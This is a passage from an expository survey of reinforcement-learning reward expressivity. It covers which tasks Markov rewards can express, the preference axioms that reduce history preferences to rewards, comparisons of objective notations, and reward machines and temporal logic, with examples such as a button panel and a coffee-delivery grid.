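AB and BA have the same average as AA and BB, (0.5, 0.5, 0.45, 0.45). Any reward therefore gives the two pairs the same average return, so it can't rank both members of one pair above both members of the other. Miura shows that several rewards, each with its own minimum return, can separate the pairs.

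### Finding a reward or ruling one out

A designer doesn't have to find the reward by trial and error. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task, and either returns a Markov reward that realizes the task or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies that should all be optimal, it works as follows:

1. List the *fringe*, which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
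2. For each acceptable policy and each fringe policy, calculate the discounted frequency of each action in each state.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to have a return at least $\varepsilon$ lower.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, to make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If the result is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

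The rewards need to stay within a fixed range, or else multiplying them all by ten would make $\varepsilon$ ten times larger.

The algorithm can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe. By the one-change-at-a-time argument, any such policy can be improved step by step until it is optimal. It must become a fringe policy before it becomes acceptable, so its return is no higher than that fringe policy's, and every acceptable policy has a higher return than every fringe policy. This leaves far fewer policies to check. On the ten-press panel, only 10 of the 1,023 sequences other than ABABABABAB are in its fringe, one for each press that could be wrong.

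For two presses with AB as the only acceptable sequence, the fringe is AA and BB. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is 0.9. One solution gives a reward of 1 for pressing A first, 1 for pressing B second, and 0 for the other two presses. If BA is also acceptable, the fringe is the same, but both of its returns must be at least $\varepsilon$ below $M$, the shared return of AB and BA. The returns of AA and BB sum to $2M$, so $\varepsilon$ can't be positive and the algorithm reports that no suitable reward exists.

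Orderings of policies or trajectories work much the same way, with one linear constraint per comparison. In all three cases, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. But the input can be very large. On the ten-press panel, the task "press B exactly once" has ten acceptable sequences, while "press B at least once" has 1,023.

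The algorithm also requires that rewards can be any number. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if rewards can take only a limited number of values, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof covers orderings of policies, with rewards of 0 or 1 that depend on the state the agent arrives in. They show that finding such a reward can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle in which every clause must contain at least one true statement.

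In the translation, each statement has one end state and its negation has another, and a reward of 1 means "true". One action leads to either of these two states with equal probability. The ordering ranks this action strictly between one that always earns 0 and one that always earns 1, so exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1. For a clause with three statements, another action leads to their three end states with equal probability. This action must rank above the one that always earns 0, so at least one of the three statements must be true. Restricting rewards to 0 and 1 can therefore make the design problem much harder.

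### One reward for several environments

To prove that a single reward may not work in several environments, Abel and colleagues use an agent that starts by moving to one of two rooms at random. In the first version of the environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its room and action 2 takes it to the other room. The second version swaps these effects. The task in both is to take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2.

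In the original version, an agent that does this ends up in room 1 and stays there, so a reward of 1 for being in room 1 and −1 for being in room 2 works. In the swapped version, the same actions take the agent to room 2 and keep it there, so the rewards have to be swapped too. No reward based only on the room works in both versions.

The proof applies only to rewards that depend on the state alone. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that also depend on the action, but this isn't one of them, because a reward of 0 for the required action in each room and −1 for the other action works in both versions.

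If the designer knows which environments are possible, the algorithm can look for one reward that satisfies the constraints from all of them. This doesn't help when the environment is unknown. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always be *able* to return to its starting state, whether or not it does. In a known environment, the designer can work out which states have a way back and penalize the rest. No Markov reward expresses this requirement in every environment, because the states with a way back differ between environments.

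### Testing random tasks

Abel and colleagues used their algorithm to estimate how often tasks are inexpressible in small environments. For each data point, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked how many a reward function could express. The environments usually had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, with randomly chosen effects for each action. Each set contained two policies by default. The researchers then varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the amount of chance in the environment, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

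In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the tasks. More tasks were expressible when the reward only had to rank good policies above bad ones. The share of expressible tasks fell as the number of acceptable policies grew. It also fell as those policies became more different from each other, which Abel and colleagues consider perhaps the most striking trend.

Skalse and Abate's rule explains much of this. If the agent can reach every state, two deterministic policies can't be the only optimal ones unless they differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, only 8 of the 80 other deterministic policies differ from a given one in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose. Random sets of policies are also a poor guide to the tasks people want, so the experiment can't show how often designers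 run into the problem.

Abel and colleagues used this algorithm to compute the reward for their learning test on the grid with the fire. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent would aim at right angles to the direction it needed to go and wait for a sideways slip to move it that way. In each of the 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning had 250 attempts of ten steps each. The researchers had expected it to learn quickly from the computed reward, which already contains much information about the right actions. But the designer had to know the acceptable policies in advance to get that reward.

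### What the results assume

Apart from that test, Abel and colleagues do not consider learning. They assume that the designer knows the environment exactly and that only deterministic policies matter. They also judge policies only by their return from the starting state, but their main example, the XOR task, remains inexpressible even if the good policies have to be better from every state.

Skalse and Abate think a reward should rank imperfect policies correctly as well as make the right ones optimal, because training in a complex environment rarely finds an optimal policy. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same standard to compare 17 ways of stating objectives, including Markov rewards. They find that many of these can express tasks that others can't. The most expressive ones can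 express everything the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical method can optimize them in general.

Abel and colleagues' most important assumption is that the state is fixed when they ask what a Markov reward can express. If the state of the two-press panel also includes which button the agent pressed first, a reward of 1 for pressing the other button second makes AB and BA the only optimal sequences.

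## When preferences over whole histories reduce to rewards

Alice, the designer who can send only rewards, might find it easier to compare complete runs than to score single steps. Suppose she can compare any two runs, including runs that depend on chance. Step-by-step rewards can replace these comparisons if and only if her preferences satisfy the five axioms that Bowling and colleagues list, four of which come from economics.

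### Four axioms and a reward with complete memory

A *history* is the record of what the agent has observed and done so far. Choosing a policy means choosing a *lottery*, which gives each possible history some probability. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for preferences among lotteries:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, Alice either prefers one or is indifferent.
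- *Transitivity*: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

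Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that Alice's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a *utility function* $u$ that assigns a number to each outcome (here, each history) such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average $u$. Only the unit and the zero point of $u$ are arbitrary.

A utility function immediately gives a history-based reward. If the agent has history $h$ and then takes step $t$, its reward is the change in utility:

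$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by the step $t$. Summing these rewards without discounting cancels every intermediate utility, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. Ranking runs by total reward is therefore the same as ranking them by $u$. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to turn any score for a whole trajectory into a sum of step rewards, provided the state identifies everything that came before.

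In the button panel example, if $u$ is 1 for a finished ABABABABAB and 0 for every other history, the result is the one-line reward that is nonzero only at the tenth press. If Alice also cares about unfinished runs, $u$ might count the correct presses before the first mistake, and the agent then gets a reward of 1 for each of those presses.

Given the four axioms, the reward hypothesis holds as long as rewards may depend on the history. Computing such rewards may require a lot of memory. The reward for ABABABABAB can be computed from the number of presses and whether there has been a mistake, but an arbitrary $u$ may depend on every detail of the past. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward.

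### The axiom that removes the memory

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. It concerns two possible continuations, A and B, and a step $t$ that might come before either. In terms of utility, it requires that

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

Putting the same step in front of both continuations may shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that depends on nothing except the step. (Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. If $\gamma(t) = 1$ and two histories are equally likely, Alice doesn't care which of them gets the extra step in front.)

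Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ such that

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. It is easy to see where the reward comes from. If B is the empty history, the axiom becomes $u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)u(A)$, so the reward for a step is the utility of that step on its own.

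Alice's preferences determine the discount, so she doesn't choose it separately. A discount of 1 at every step gives a plain sum of rewards, and a constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return. A discount of 0 at some step ends the episode, since nothing after that step counts.

The XOR task breaks the new axiom. Suppose the two-press panel counts presses, and Alice gives AB and BA a utility of 1 and AA and BB a utility of 0. Let $d$ be the utility of pressing B second minus that of pressing A second, each taken as a history on its own. Then

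$$\begin{aligned} u(AB) - u(AA) &= 1 = \gamma(A)\,d,\\ u(BB) - u(BA) &= -1 = \gamma(B)\,d. \end{aligned}$$

The first line requires a positive $d$ and the second a negative one, so no discounts between 0 and 1 can satisfy both. Discounts above 1 wouldn't help either, because the value of the second press depends on the first, and multiplying by a positive factor can't reverse which continuation is better.

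A discount that varies from step to step does make some other tasks expressible. With a fixed discount, a reward that singles out ABABABABAB has to give partial credit for near misses. With a variable discount, Alice can set the discount to 1 after a correct press and 0 after a wrong one, and give a reward of 1 only for a correct tenth press. ABABABABAB then has a return of 1, and each of the other 1,023 sequences has a return of 0. The discount acts as one bit of memory, with the same effect as ending the run at the first mistake. On the two-press panel, a variable discount raises the number of sets of sequences that can be the optimal set from nine to 13, out of 15. The remaining two are the same two that fail the looser standard.

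### Earlier versions of the extra axiom

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that a fixed discount is too restrictive. In the paper's example, an agent walks forever beside a cliff on a low, middle or high path, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis assigns utilities of 100, 0 and 50 to staying on the low, middle and high paths, respectively, and further utilities to four routes with jumps. With one state per path and a discount of 0.9, five of these seven utilities determine all the rewards. Those rewards give the wrong values for the other two routes and put them in the wrong order. The order is wrong for every fixed discount below 1, although the utilities do not look irrational at first sight.

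Pitis ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, not trajectories. A trajectory may avoid disaster only by luck, and it isn't clear whether to judge it by what happened or by what could have happened. Pitis assumes that preferences don't depend on the time or on earlier events, and adds three axioms to the classical four. Under the first, two policies that produce the same behaviour must be equally good. Under the second, a plan that is better before an action must still be better after it. The third is a mild form of impatience. The result is a reward with a discount that depends on the state and action and can exceed 1, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

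Pitis also shows that, for any preferences that satisfy these axioms, some reward with a fixed discount gives optimal policies the right values. Errors appear only when the reward is used to rank worse policies, so they matter less to designers who only want the best behaviour.

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) rank lotteries over finite trajectories, which they consider simpler, and need only one extra axiom. This axiom, *memorylessness*, requires that the past not affect which of two continuations is better. It leads to a reward for each step and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. They then add stricter axioms to get simpler rewards.

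| Source | What Alice ranks | Added to the four axioms | Form of the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Starting states paired with policies | Three axioms and an assumption | Reward plus a discount that may exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite trajectories | Memorylessness | Reward plus a positive multiplier |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite trajectories | Additivity | Plain sum of rewards |
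| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite trajectories | Path-obliviousness | A score for the end state minus a score for the start state |
| Bowling and colleagues | Histories of observations and actions | Temporal γ-indifference | Reward plus a discount between 0 and 1 |

Temporal γ-indifference includes two of the other axioms as special cases. It is equivalent to additivity when the discount is 1 at every step, and to memorylessness when the discount can be any positive number.

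Under path-obliviousness, only where the agent starts and ends matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where *how* the athlete performs matters. An exact action sequence is like gymnastics in this respect. A Markov reward is still possible if each move earns points that are added up, because such scoring satisfies additivity. It can fail when the points for one move depend on an earlier move.

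Under all these results, preferences that depend on the past can still reduce to rewards if more of the past is put into the state. Pitis describes how to do this without storing everything. Two histories that end in the same state can share one entry in memory if Alice would rank all the agent's future policies the same way after both. But some preferences need infinitely many entries even when the environment has finitely many states.

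### Three kinds of task that rewards rarely capture

Skalse and Abate think the axioms are hard to apply in practice, and instead study three kinds of task that people want. They keep the discount fixed and require the reward to rank every policy correctly.

In a *multi-objective* task, an agent balances several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace them only if the balance amounts to a weighted sum. This resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose pressing A adds a point to one total, pressing B adds a point to another, and the agent's score is the smaller total. After two presses, AB and BA score 1 while AA and BB score 0, which is the XOR task again. A single Markov reward also cannot express strict priority of one objective over another, except in trivial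 cases, or the goal of maximizing one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

In a *risk-sensitive* task, the designer might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a curved function to the return before averaging. With a square root, for example, the guaranteed return scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce the curved return for all conceivable trajectories if the discount is at least 0.5, because two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories the same way have returns that differ only in scale and starting point. The proof includes trajectories that cannot occur in the environment. If the environment branches like a tree, so that no two histories lead to the same state, as with the button panel that records every press, the designer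 can reproduce any curve, but only by knowing the environment in detail.

In a *modal* task, the agent's score depends on what it *could* do. For example, the agent might have to avoid any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one, which is stricter than avoiding the unsafe states themselves. The stricter rule helps if the training simulation underestimates the danger. As with the agent that must always be able to return to its start, an ordinary reward can express such a task in any one known environment, but not in all environments at once.

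Risk-averse, modal and multi-objective tasks fail for different reasons. Risk aversion about the return of a run satisfies the four classical axioms and violates only temporal γ-indifference, so a history-based reward can express it. Modal tasks fall outside the framework because two identical histories can differ in what else was possible. Multi-objective tasks can violate independence when the score depends on averages over many runs. In the button example, AA and BB each score 0, but choosing between them by coin toss gives an average of one point on each total, which scores 1.

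These tasks may still be learnable, and Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for particular tasks in all three groups. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the state and the rewards the same and change how the agent combines the rewards. The agent can maximize its highest single reward, which matters in drug discovery, or its lowest, which matters in driving. It can still work backwards because it can compute these quantities one reward at a time. For example, the highest reward in a run is either the first one or the highest of the rest. A mean requires tracking two figures, the sum and the number of steps. Tang and colleagues adapted several standard learning algorithms in this way and also applied the method to an investment portfolio.

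### Comparing 17 ways of stating objectives

A designer who finds Markov rewards too limited can use reward machines, which add a small memory and can express everything Markov rewards can and more. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 notations, including these two. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first notation can express every ranking of policies that the second can, in every finite environment. Often, neither notation in a pair can express everything the other can.

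Temporal logic, which states tasks with words such as "always" and "eventually", can distinguish similar policies more sharply than Markov rewards can. For the task "never press B" in an endless run, a policy that never presses B succeeds, but one that presses it once in a million steps on average is certain to fail eventually. Markov rewards and reward machines can't reproduce this jump from success to failure, because a tiny change in the policy changes their returns only slightly. However, a temporal logic formula is either true or false of a run, so it can't rank three fixed routes in strict order, which a Markov reward can do easily. Maximizing the *average* reward per step over an endless run also allows sharp jumps, but it ignores anything that happens only at the beginning.

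Subramani and colleagues also distinguish between applying a function to the return of each run and applying it to the average return. Only the second can express "make this happen at least half the time, and don't care about doing better", because any score for individual runs that favours the event also rewards making it more frequent. Another notation adds a term for how randomly the policy acts. Five notations can each express rankings that none of the other four can: a function of the average return, the added randomness term, reward machines, temporal logic and average reward.

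The most expressive notations get their power in ways that are of little use to a learning algorithm. One of them applies a function to the return of each run. On the button panel, suppose every B earns 1 and the discount is 0.5. Each of the 1,024 sequences then has a different return, and that of ABABABABAB is 0.666015625. A function that gives 1 for exactly this number and 0 for any other singles out the sequence. Subramani and colleagues use the same method to show that such functions can express any score for whole trajectories. But a sequence with only the last press wrong has a return of 0.6640625 and scores 0, so getting close doesn't help the agent. To plan ahead, the agent also has to keep track of its return so far, which here amounts to remembering every press.

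Another highly expressive notation applies a function to the averages of several rewards, and may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. For a grid with 100 squares and four actions, that is 40,000 rewards. The most expressive notation is a direct ranking of all policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive notations are impractical to optimize, but they didn't test this. Restricting the functions to smooth ones might make some of these notations usable, but would make them less expressive.

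### Goals as a language

Abel and Ho treat all such notations, including rewards, as languages. Two goals can mean the same thing but differ in how useful they are. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" favour much the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan for because a person can start from one dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid.

Combining goals can also give a different result from combining the behaviours that pursue them. In one of their examples, a rat wants a large cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the large cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals and then planning gives a route that collects all three.

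The table of goal languages lists what each language can express and what it makes easy. The main convenience is dynamic programming, which computes earlier values from later ones.

| Goal language | Supports dynamic programming? | Expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Yes | Baseline |
| Average reward per step | Yes | Greater |
| Risk-sensitive objectives | Yes | Greater |
| Full distribution of returns | Yes | Same |
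| Rewards with constraints | Yes | Greater |
| Objectives in strict order of priority | No | Greater |
| Reaching a good-enough level | Unknown | Greater |
| Optimal for every discount close enough to 1 | Yes | Greater |
| First-order logic | Yes | Same |
| Temporal logic | Yes | Greater, including order in time |
| Programs that compute rewards | Varies | Greater, including order in time |

The word "greater" is too strong for at least one row of the table. Average reward can express some rankings that Markov rewards can't, but Subramani and colleagues prove that Markov rewards can also express some that average reward can't. The table is still useful because it shows that gaining expressive power doesn't always mean giving up dynamic programming, which most of the richer languages in it support in some form.

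### Is it unreasonable to break the axioms?

If every sensible goal obeys the five axioms, Markov rewards can express every sensible goal. Bowling and colleagues come close to this premise for transitivity, since they hold that no coherent goal can involve circular preferences. They also reject human irrationality as a counterexample, because people can pursue rational goals badly. Pitis argues that without strong assumptions about preferences, an observer could infer little about future behaviour from past behaviour, but mostly declines to defend the four classical axioms on their merits.

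Some objectives that break the axioms look like mistakes. Suppose a cautious designer scores a policy by its average return minus twice the variance. A policy that always returns 0 scores 0. A policy that returns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise has an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so it scores −0.125. The designer would choose the first policy, even though the second can never return less and sometimes returns more.

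Other cases are harder to dismiss. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues discuss the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. Completeness allows Alice to be indifferent between a walk on the beach and a breakfast, but it doesn't allow her to find them incomparable. If she were indifferent, a slight improvement to the breakfast should make her prefer it. Many people would still find the choice no easier, which suggests that they weren't indifferent.

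Abel and colleagues also cite the Allais paradox against independence. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance as well. People have long disputed whether this pattern is an error or reasonable caution about losing a sure thing. Fairness gives a stronger case against independence. If two people need the only dose of a medicine, tossing a coin can seem better than giving it to either one. Independence rules out that preference when the two outcomes are equally good. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection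 to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967.

Of these axioms, temporal γ-indifference is the hardest to defend as a requirement of rationality. A cook who wants to salt the soup once has a coherent goal, even though the value of adding salt depends on whether the cook has already added it. This preference violates the axiom only if the state doesn't record whether the soup has been salted, and adding that information to the state fixes the problem. Objections to completeness or independence are more serious for a designer, because extra memory doesn't help. The agent has to act regardless, so someone must settle the comparisons Alice left open, and the finished reward doesn't show which comparisons she made herself.

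Abel and colleagues want designers to know which axioms they accept when they use a reward, and they point out that preferences are only one way to express goals. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms goals should obey, and whether theorists should start with the notation or the preferences behind it. Starting with preferences would raise questions about how much computation a goal requires and how long its description is, which they think this line of work has somewhat neglected.

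## Giving the reward a memory: reward machines and temporal logic

Several tasks that no Markov reward can express need only a little memory. For example, an agent that must press AB or BA only has to remember its first press. A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that provides this memory. It tracks events and determines which reward applies at each stage of a task.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a machine by five things:

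- a finite set of machine states
- the machine state in which every run starts
- any machine states in which the run ends
- a rule that gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the events that have just occurred
- a rule that gives the reward function for each machine state

In the simplest machines, the last rule gives a number for each combination of machine state and events. A *labelling function* turns each step in the environment into a list of these events, such as "coffee" or "office".

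In their main example, an agent moves around a grid. It has to fetch coffee and then deliver it to an office, without stepping on any of the decorations, which would break. The machine needs two states besides the end:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Coffee | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Decoration | End | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Office | End | 1 |
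| Carrying coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
| Either | Anything else | No change | 0 |

If the agent walks into the office first, nothing happens. If it then picks up coffee, the machine moves to its second state, and the next visit to the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the run.

Arriving at the office can therefore earn 0 or 1, so the reward isn't Markov if the state is only the agent's square. The square and the machine state together determine the reward, so Toro Icarte and colleagues treat each pair $(s, u)$ of an environment state and a machine state as a single state, which makes the reward Markov. On a grid of 100 squares, the agent has to choose an action in 200 such pairs. It can head for the coffee on one visit to a square and for the office on the next.

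Any standard learning algorithm works on these pairs. An algorithm that also has access to the machine can learn faster, because it can calculate what each step would have earned in every other machine state. So an agent that reaches the office without coffee still learns how to get there. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this addition converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair, but the theorem doesn't bound how long that takes.

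### What a finite memory can distinguish

On the button panel whose state records nothing, a machine with two states is enough for ABABABABAB. The machine switches state at every press, and a press earns 1 if it is A in the first state or B in the second. The whole reward table has four numbers, compared with 20 on the panel that counts presses, because the sequence has a simple pattern. AAAAAAAAAB has no such shortcut. It needs ten machine states, since the agent has to tell the last press from each of the nine before it. (A designer could also use the machine state to block wrong presses outright, a technique called action masking.)

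"Press B exactly once" could not be expressed even on the panel that counts presses. A reward machine can express it with three states, one for no B, one for a single B and one for more than one B. The first B earns 1, the second B earns −1 and everything else earns 0. Without discounting, the return is 1 for every sequence with exactly one B and 0 for every other sequence.

A reward machine can express any reward that depends only on which of a finite list of *regular expressions* the history fits. A regular expression is a pattern built from single events by sequence, choice and repetition. For example, $(AB)^*$ stands for AB repeated any number of times.

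A reward machine can't count without limit, because it has a finite number of states. Suppose a run can have any length, and the agent should press A as often as it likes and then press B equally often. A machine with 100 states can't check this. The agent might press A anywhere from 0 to 100 times, which makes 101 possibilities, so at least two of them must lead to the same state. From that state, the machine gives the same rewards for the same later presses, although the two cases require different numbers of Bs. A machine with more states can count higher, but it still has a limit. If every run ends after ten presses, a small machine is enough, because it only has to count to ten.

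Richer machines remove the limit, but their memory can become very large. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters that events can raise or lower, and the counters can affect the machine's next state. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list that the machine can change only at the top. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and then retrace its route exactly. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes it on the way back.

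A stack that records up to ten moves in four directions can have 1,398,101 different contents, and an agent that sees the whole stack may have to learn what to do for each. But to retrace its route, the agent only needs the top entry, which has five possible values, including "empty". Counters don't allow this reduction. Varricchione and colleagues show that for a closely related task, checking that the second half of a sequence mirrors the first, the number of possible counter values grows exponentially with the sequence's length.

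### Saying it in temporal logic

A designer can also state the task as a formula. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify systems, adds a few operators to ordinary logic. $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually", $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". The coffee task becomes

$$\mathsf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{office}) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{decoration}$$

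The formula requires that the agent eventually gets coffee, then eventually reaches the office, and never steps on a decoration. This is slightly stricter than the machine, which stops at the delivery. An LTL formula describes an endless run, so stepping on a decoration after the delivery also violates it.

The agent's objective is to maximize the probability that the formula is true. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked when an algorithm can guarantee that the agent will very probably have a policy close to the best one after a limited number of steps in an unknown environment. They proved that this is possible if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true.

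"Eventually reach the goal" fails this test. In their example, the agent has two actions. One leads to the goal with a small probability $p$, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. If it repeats the right action forever, it is certain to reach the goal. But it can't tell the two actions apart until one of them takes it to the goal or the trap. If $p$ is one in a billion, a million attempts give it only about a 0.1% chance of finding out. For any number of attempts, there is a $p$ small enough to make that chance negligible.

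A discounted reward avoids the problem by making such distant success almost worthless. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for the goal, the right action is worth only about 0.00000001 more than the wrong one, so a wrong guess loses almost no discounted reward. A designer who wants to keep the formula can add a deadline, assume more about the environment (such as a minimum for $p$), or change the meaning of the operators, as Littman and colleagues do in their variant of the logic. The theorem poses no problem for ABABABABAB, because ten presses are always enough to tell whether the agent got it right.

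Software can translate many temporal formulas into reward machines. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) write in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that the resulting machines are typically large, which can make the original task hard to recognize. They instead write the stages of the task as a small machine and use formulas only to define its events. Each formula states a condition on measurements over time, such as a car keeping a safe distance, and also gives a number for how clearly the condition holds. They apply this method to a grid with a key and a door, balancing a pole and highway driving.

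### Ten events, in one order or in any order

If ten events must happen in a fixed order, the machine needs 11 states, one for each number of completed events from zero to ten. If they can happen in any order, it has to track which events have happened, which takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states because each event is either done or not. These states cover all 3,628,800 possible orders because the machine doesn't need to record the order of past events.

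| Events | Machine states, fixed order | Machine states, any order | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 120 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Each machine state adds to what the agent must learn. On a grid with 100 squares and four actions, a learning table for ten events has 4,000 entries if the order is fixed and 409,200 if the events can happen in any order, leaving out the end state. So "do all ten" is harder to learn with this method than a fixed order, even though it is a simpler instruction to give.

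Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) try to address this problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*. In one of their tasks, an agent collects boxes from a grid and takes them to a station. The designer writes a short machine that only counts the remaining boxes, and software expands it. A direct expansion creates separate machine states for histories that differ only in the order of past events. In an *agenda reward machine*, each state has a label that includes the remaining subtasks, and states with the same label merge.

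A *coupled reward machine* then splits each of these states by subtask, so that "boxes 1 and 2 remain" becomes "fetch box 1" and "fetch box 2". The agent learns one policy per subtask and uses it regardless of which other subtasks remain. For ten subtasks on the grid above, the policies take 4,000 table entries, as many as for a fixed order. The agent chooses the next subtask using a separate table of how many steps it expects the rest of the task to take. In the two-box example, the task would take 12 steps starting with box 1 and 10 starting with box 2, so the agent starts with box 2.

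This second table still grows exponentially. With ten subtasks, it has 5,120 entries, one for each pairing of a set of remaining subtasks with the next one to attempt. But each entry is a single number, whereas each state of an ordinary machine needs a whole policy.

Learning the subtasks separately can also make the whole task take longer, because an agent that always takes the quickest route to coffee may end up at a machine far from the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues found this fault in their own method of training each stage separately. Levina and colleagues correct for it by making the reward for finishing a subtask depend on the length of the whole run. They prove that their algorithm, QCoRM, can still find the best overall solution when it stores its values in tables.

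They compared QCoRM with earlier algorithms in four environments, with ten training runs each and a limit of a million steps:

- On grids with two to eight boxes, QCoRM found an optimal policy for both two and eight boxes. A method that trains each stage separately was fastest with two boxes but failed with eight. Ordinary reward machines ran out of memory above five boxes.
- In the coffee environment, with deliveries to as many as six offices, QCoRM learned faster than the other methods.
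- In a game of touching up to five moving balls, it was again the fastest. When the researchers removed the correction for the length of the run, the agent settled on worse solutions.
- A simulated running robot had to reach several positions. With three, QCoRM was slower at first than some of the older methods. With four, it was the only one to succeed.

QCoRM's running time grew linearly with the number of subtasks, while that of the two main alternatives grew exponentially. In all these tests, the agent started each map from the same position. If the starting position varied, the best way to reach one ball could depend on which ball comes next, and a single policy per ball might no longer be enough.

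Reusing policies also helps with fixed sequences. If an agent has to visit place A, then B, then A again, an ordinary machine needs three policies and a coupled one needs two.

### Machines that fix too much

A designer can avoid the growth by choosing one order, but it may be a bad one. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, give the example of building a bridge in a grid world based on Minecraft. An iron bridge requires wood, iron and a visit to a factory. A rope bridge requires wood, grass and a visit to a toolshed. A machine that requires wood, then iron, then the factory is correct in the sense that an agent following it builds a bridge. But if the agent starts beside the iron, or near grass and a toolshed, it has to take an unnecessarily long route.

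Their method builds a machine that allows every possible plan:

1. The designer describes each high-level action, such as "get wood" or "use factory", by what must be true beforehand and what it changes.
2. A planning algorithm lists all *partial-order plans* for the goal. Such a plan fixes the order of two actions only where one has to come first, so wood and iron can come in either order but both must precede the factory.
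3. The machine gets a state for every partial history that some plan allows, plus one for the goal.
4. A machine transition that reaches the goal earns 0 and every other transition earns −1.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan. It is also the best policy for the task itself if the designer's description includes every event in the quickest solution. For example, if the description omits that grass can make a bridge, the machine leaves out rope bridges.

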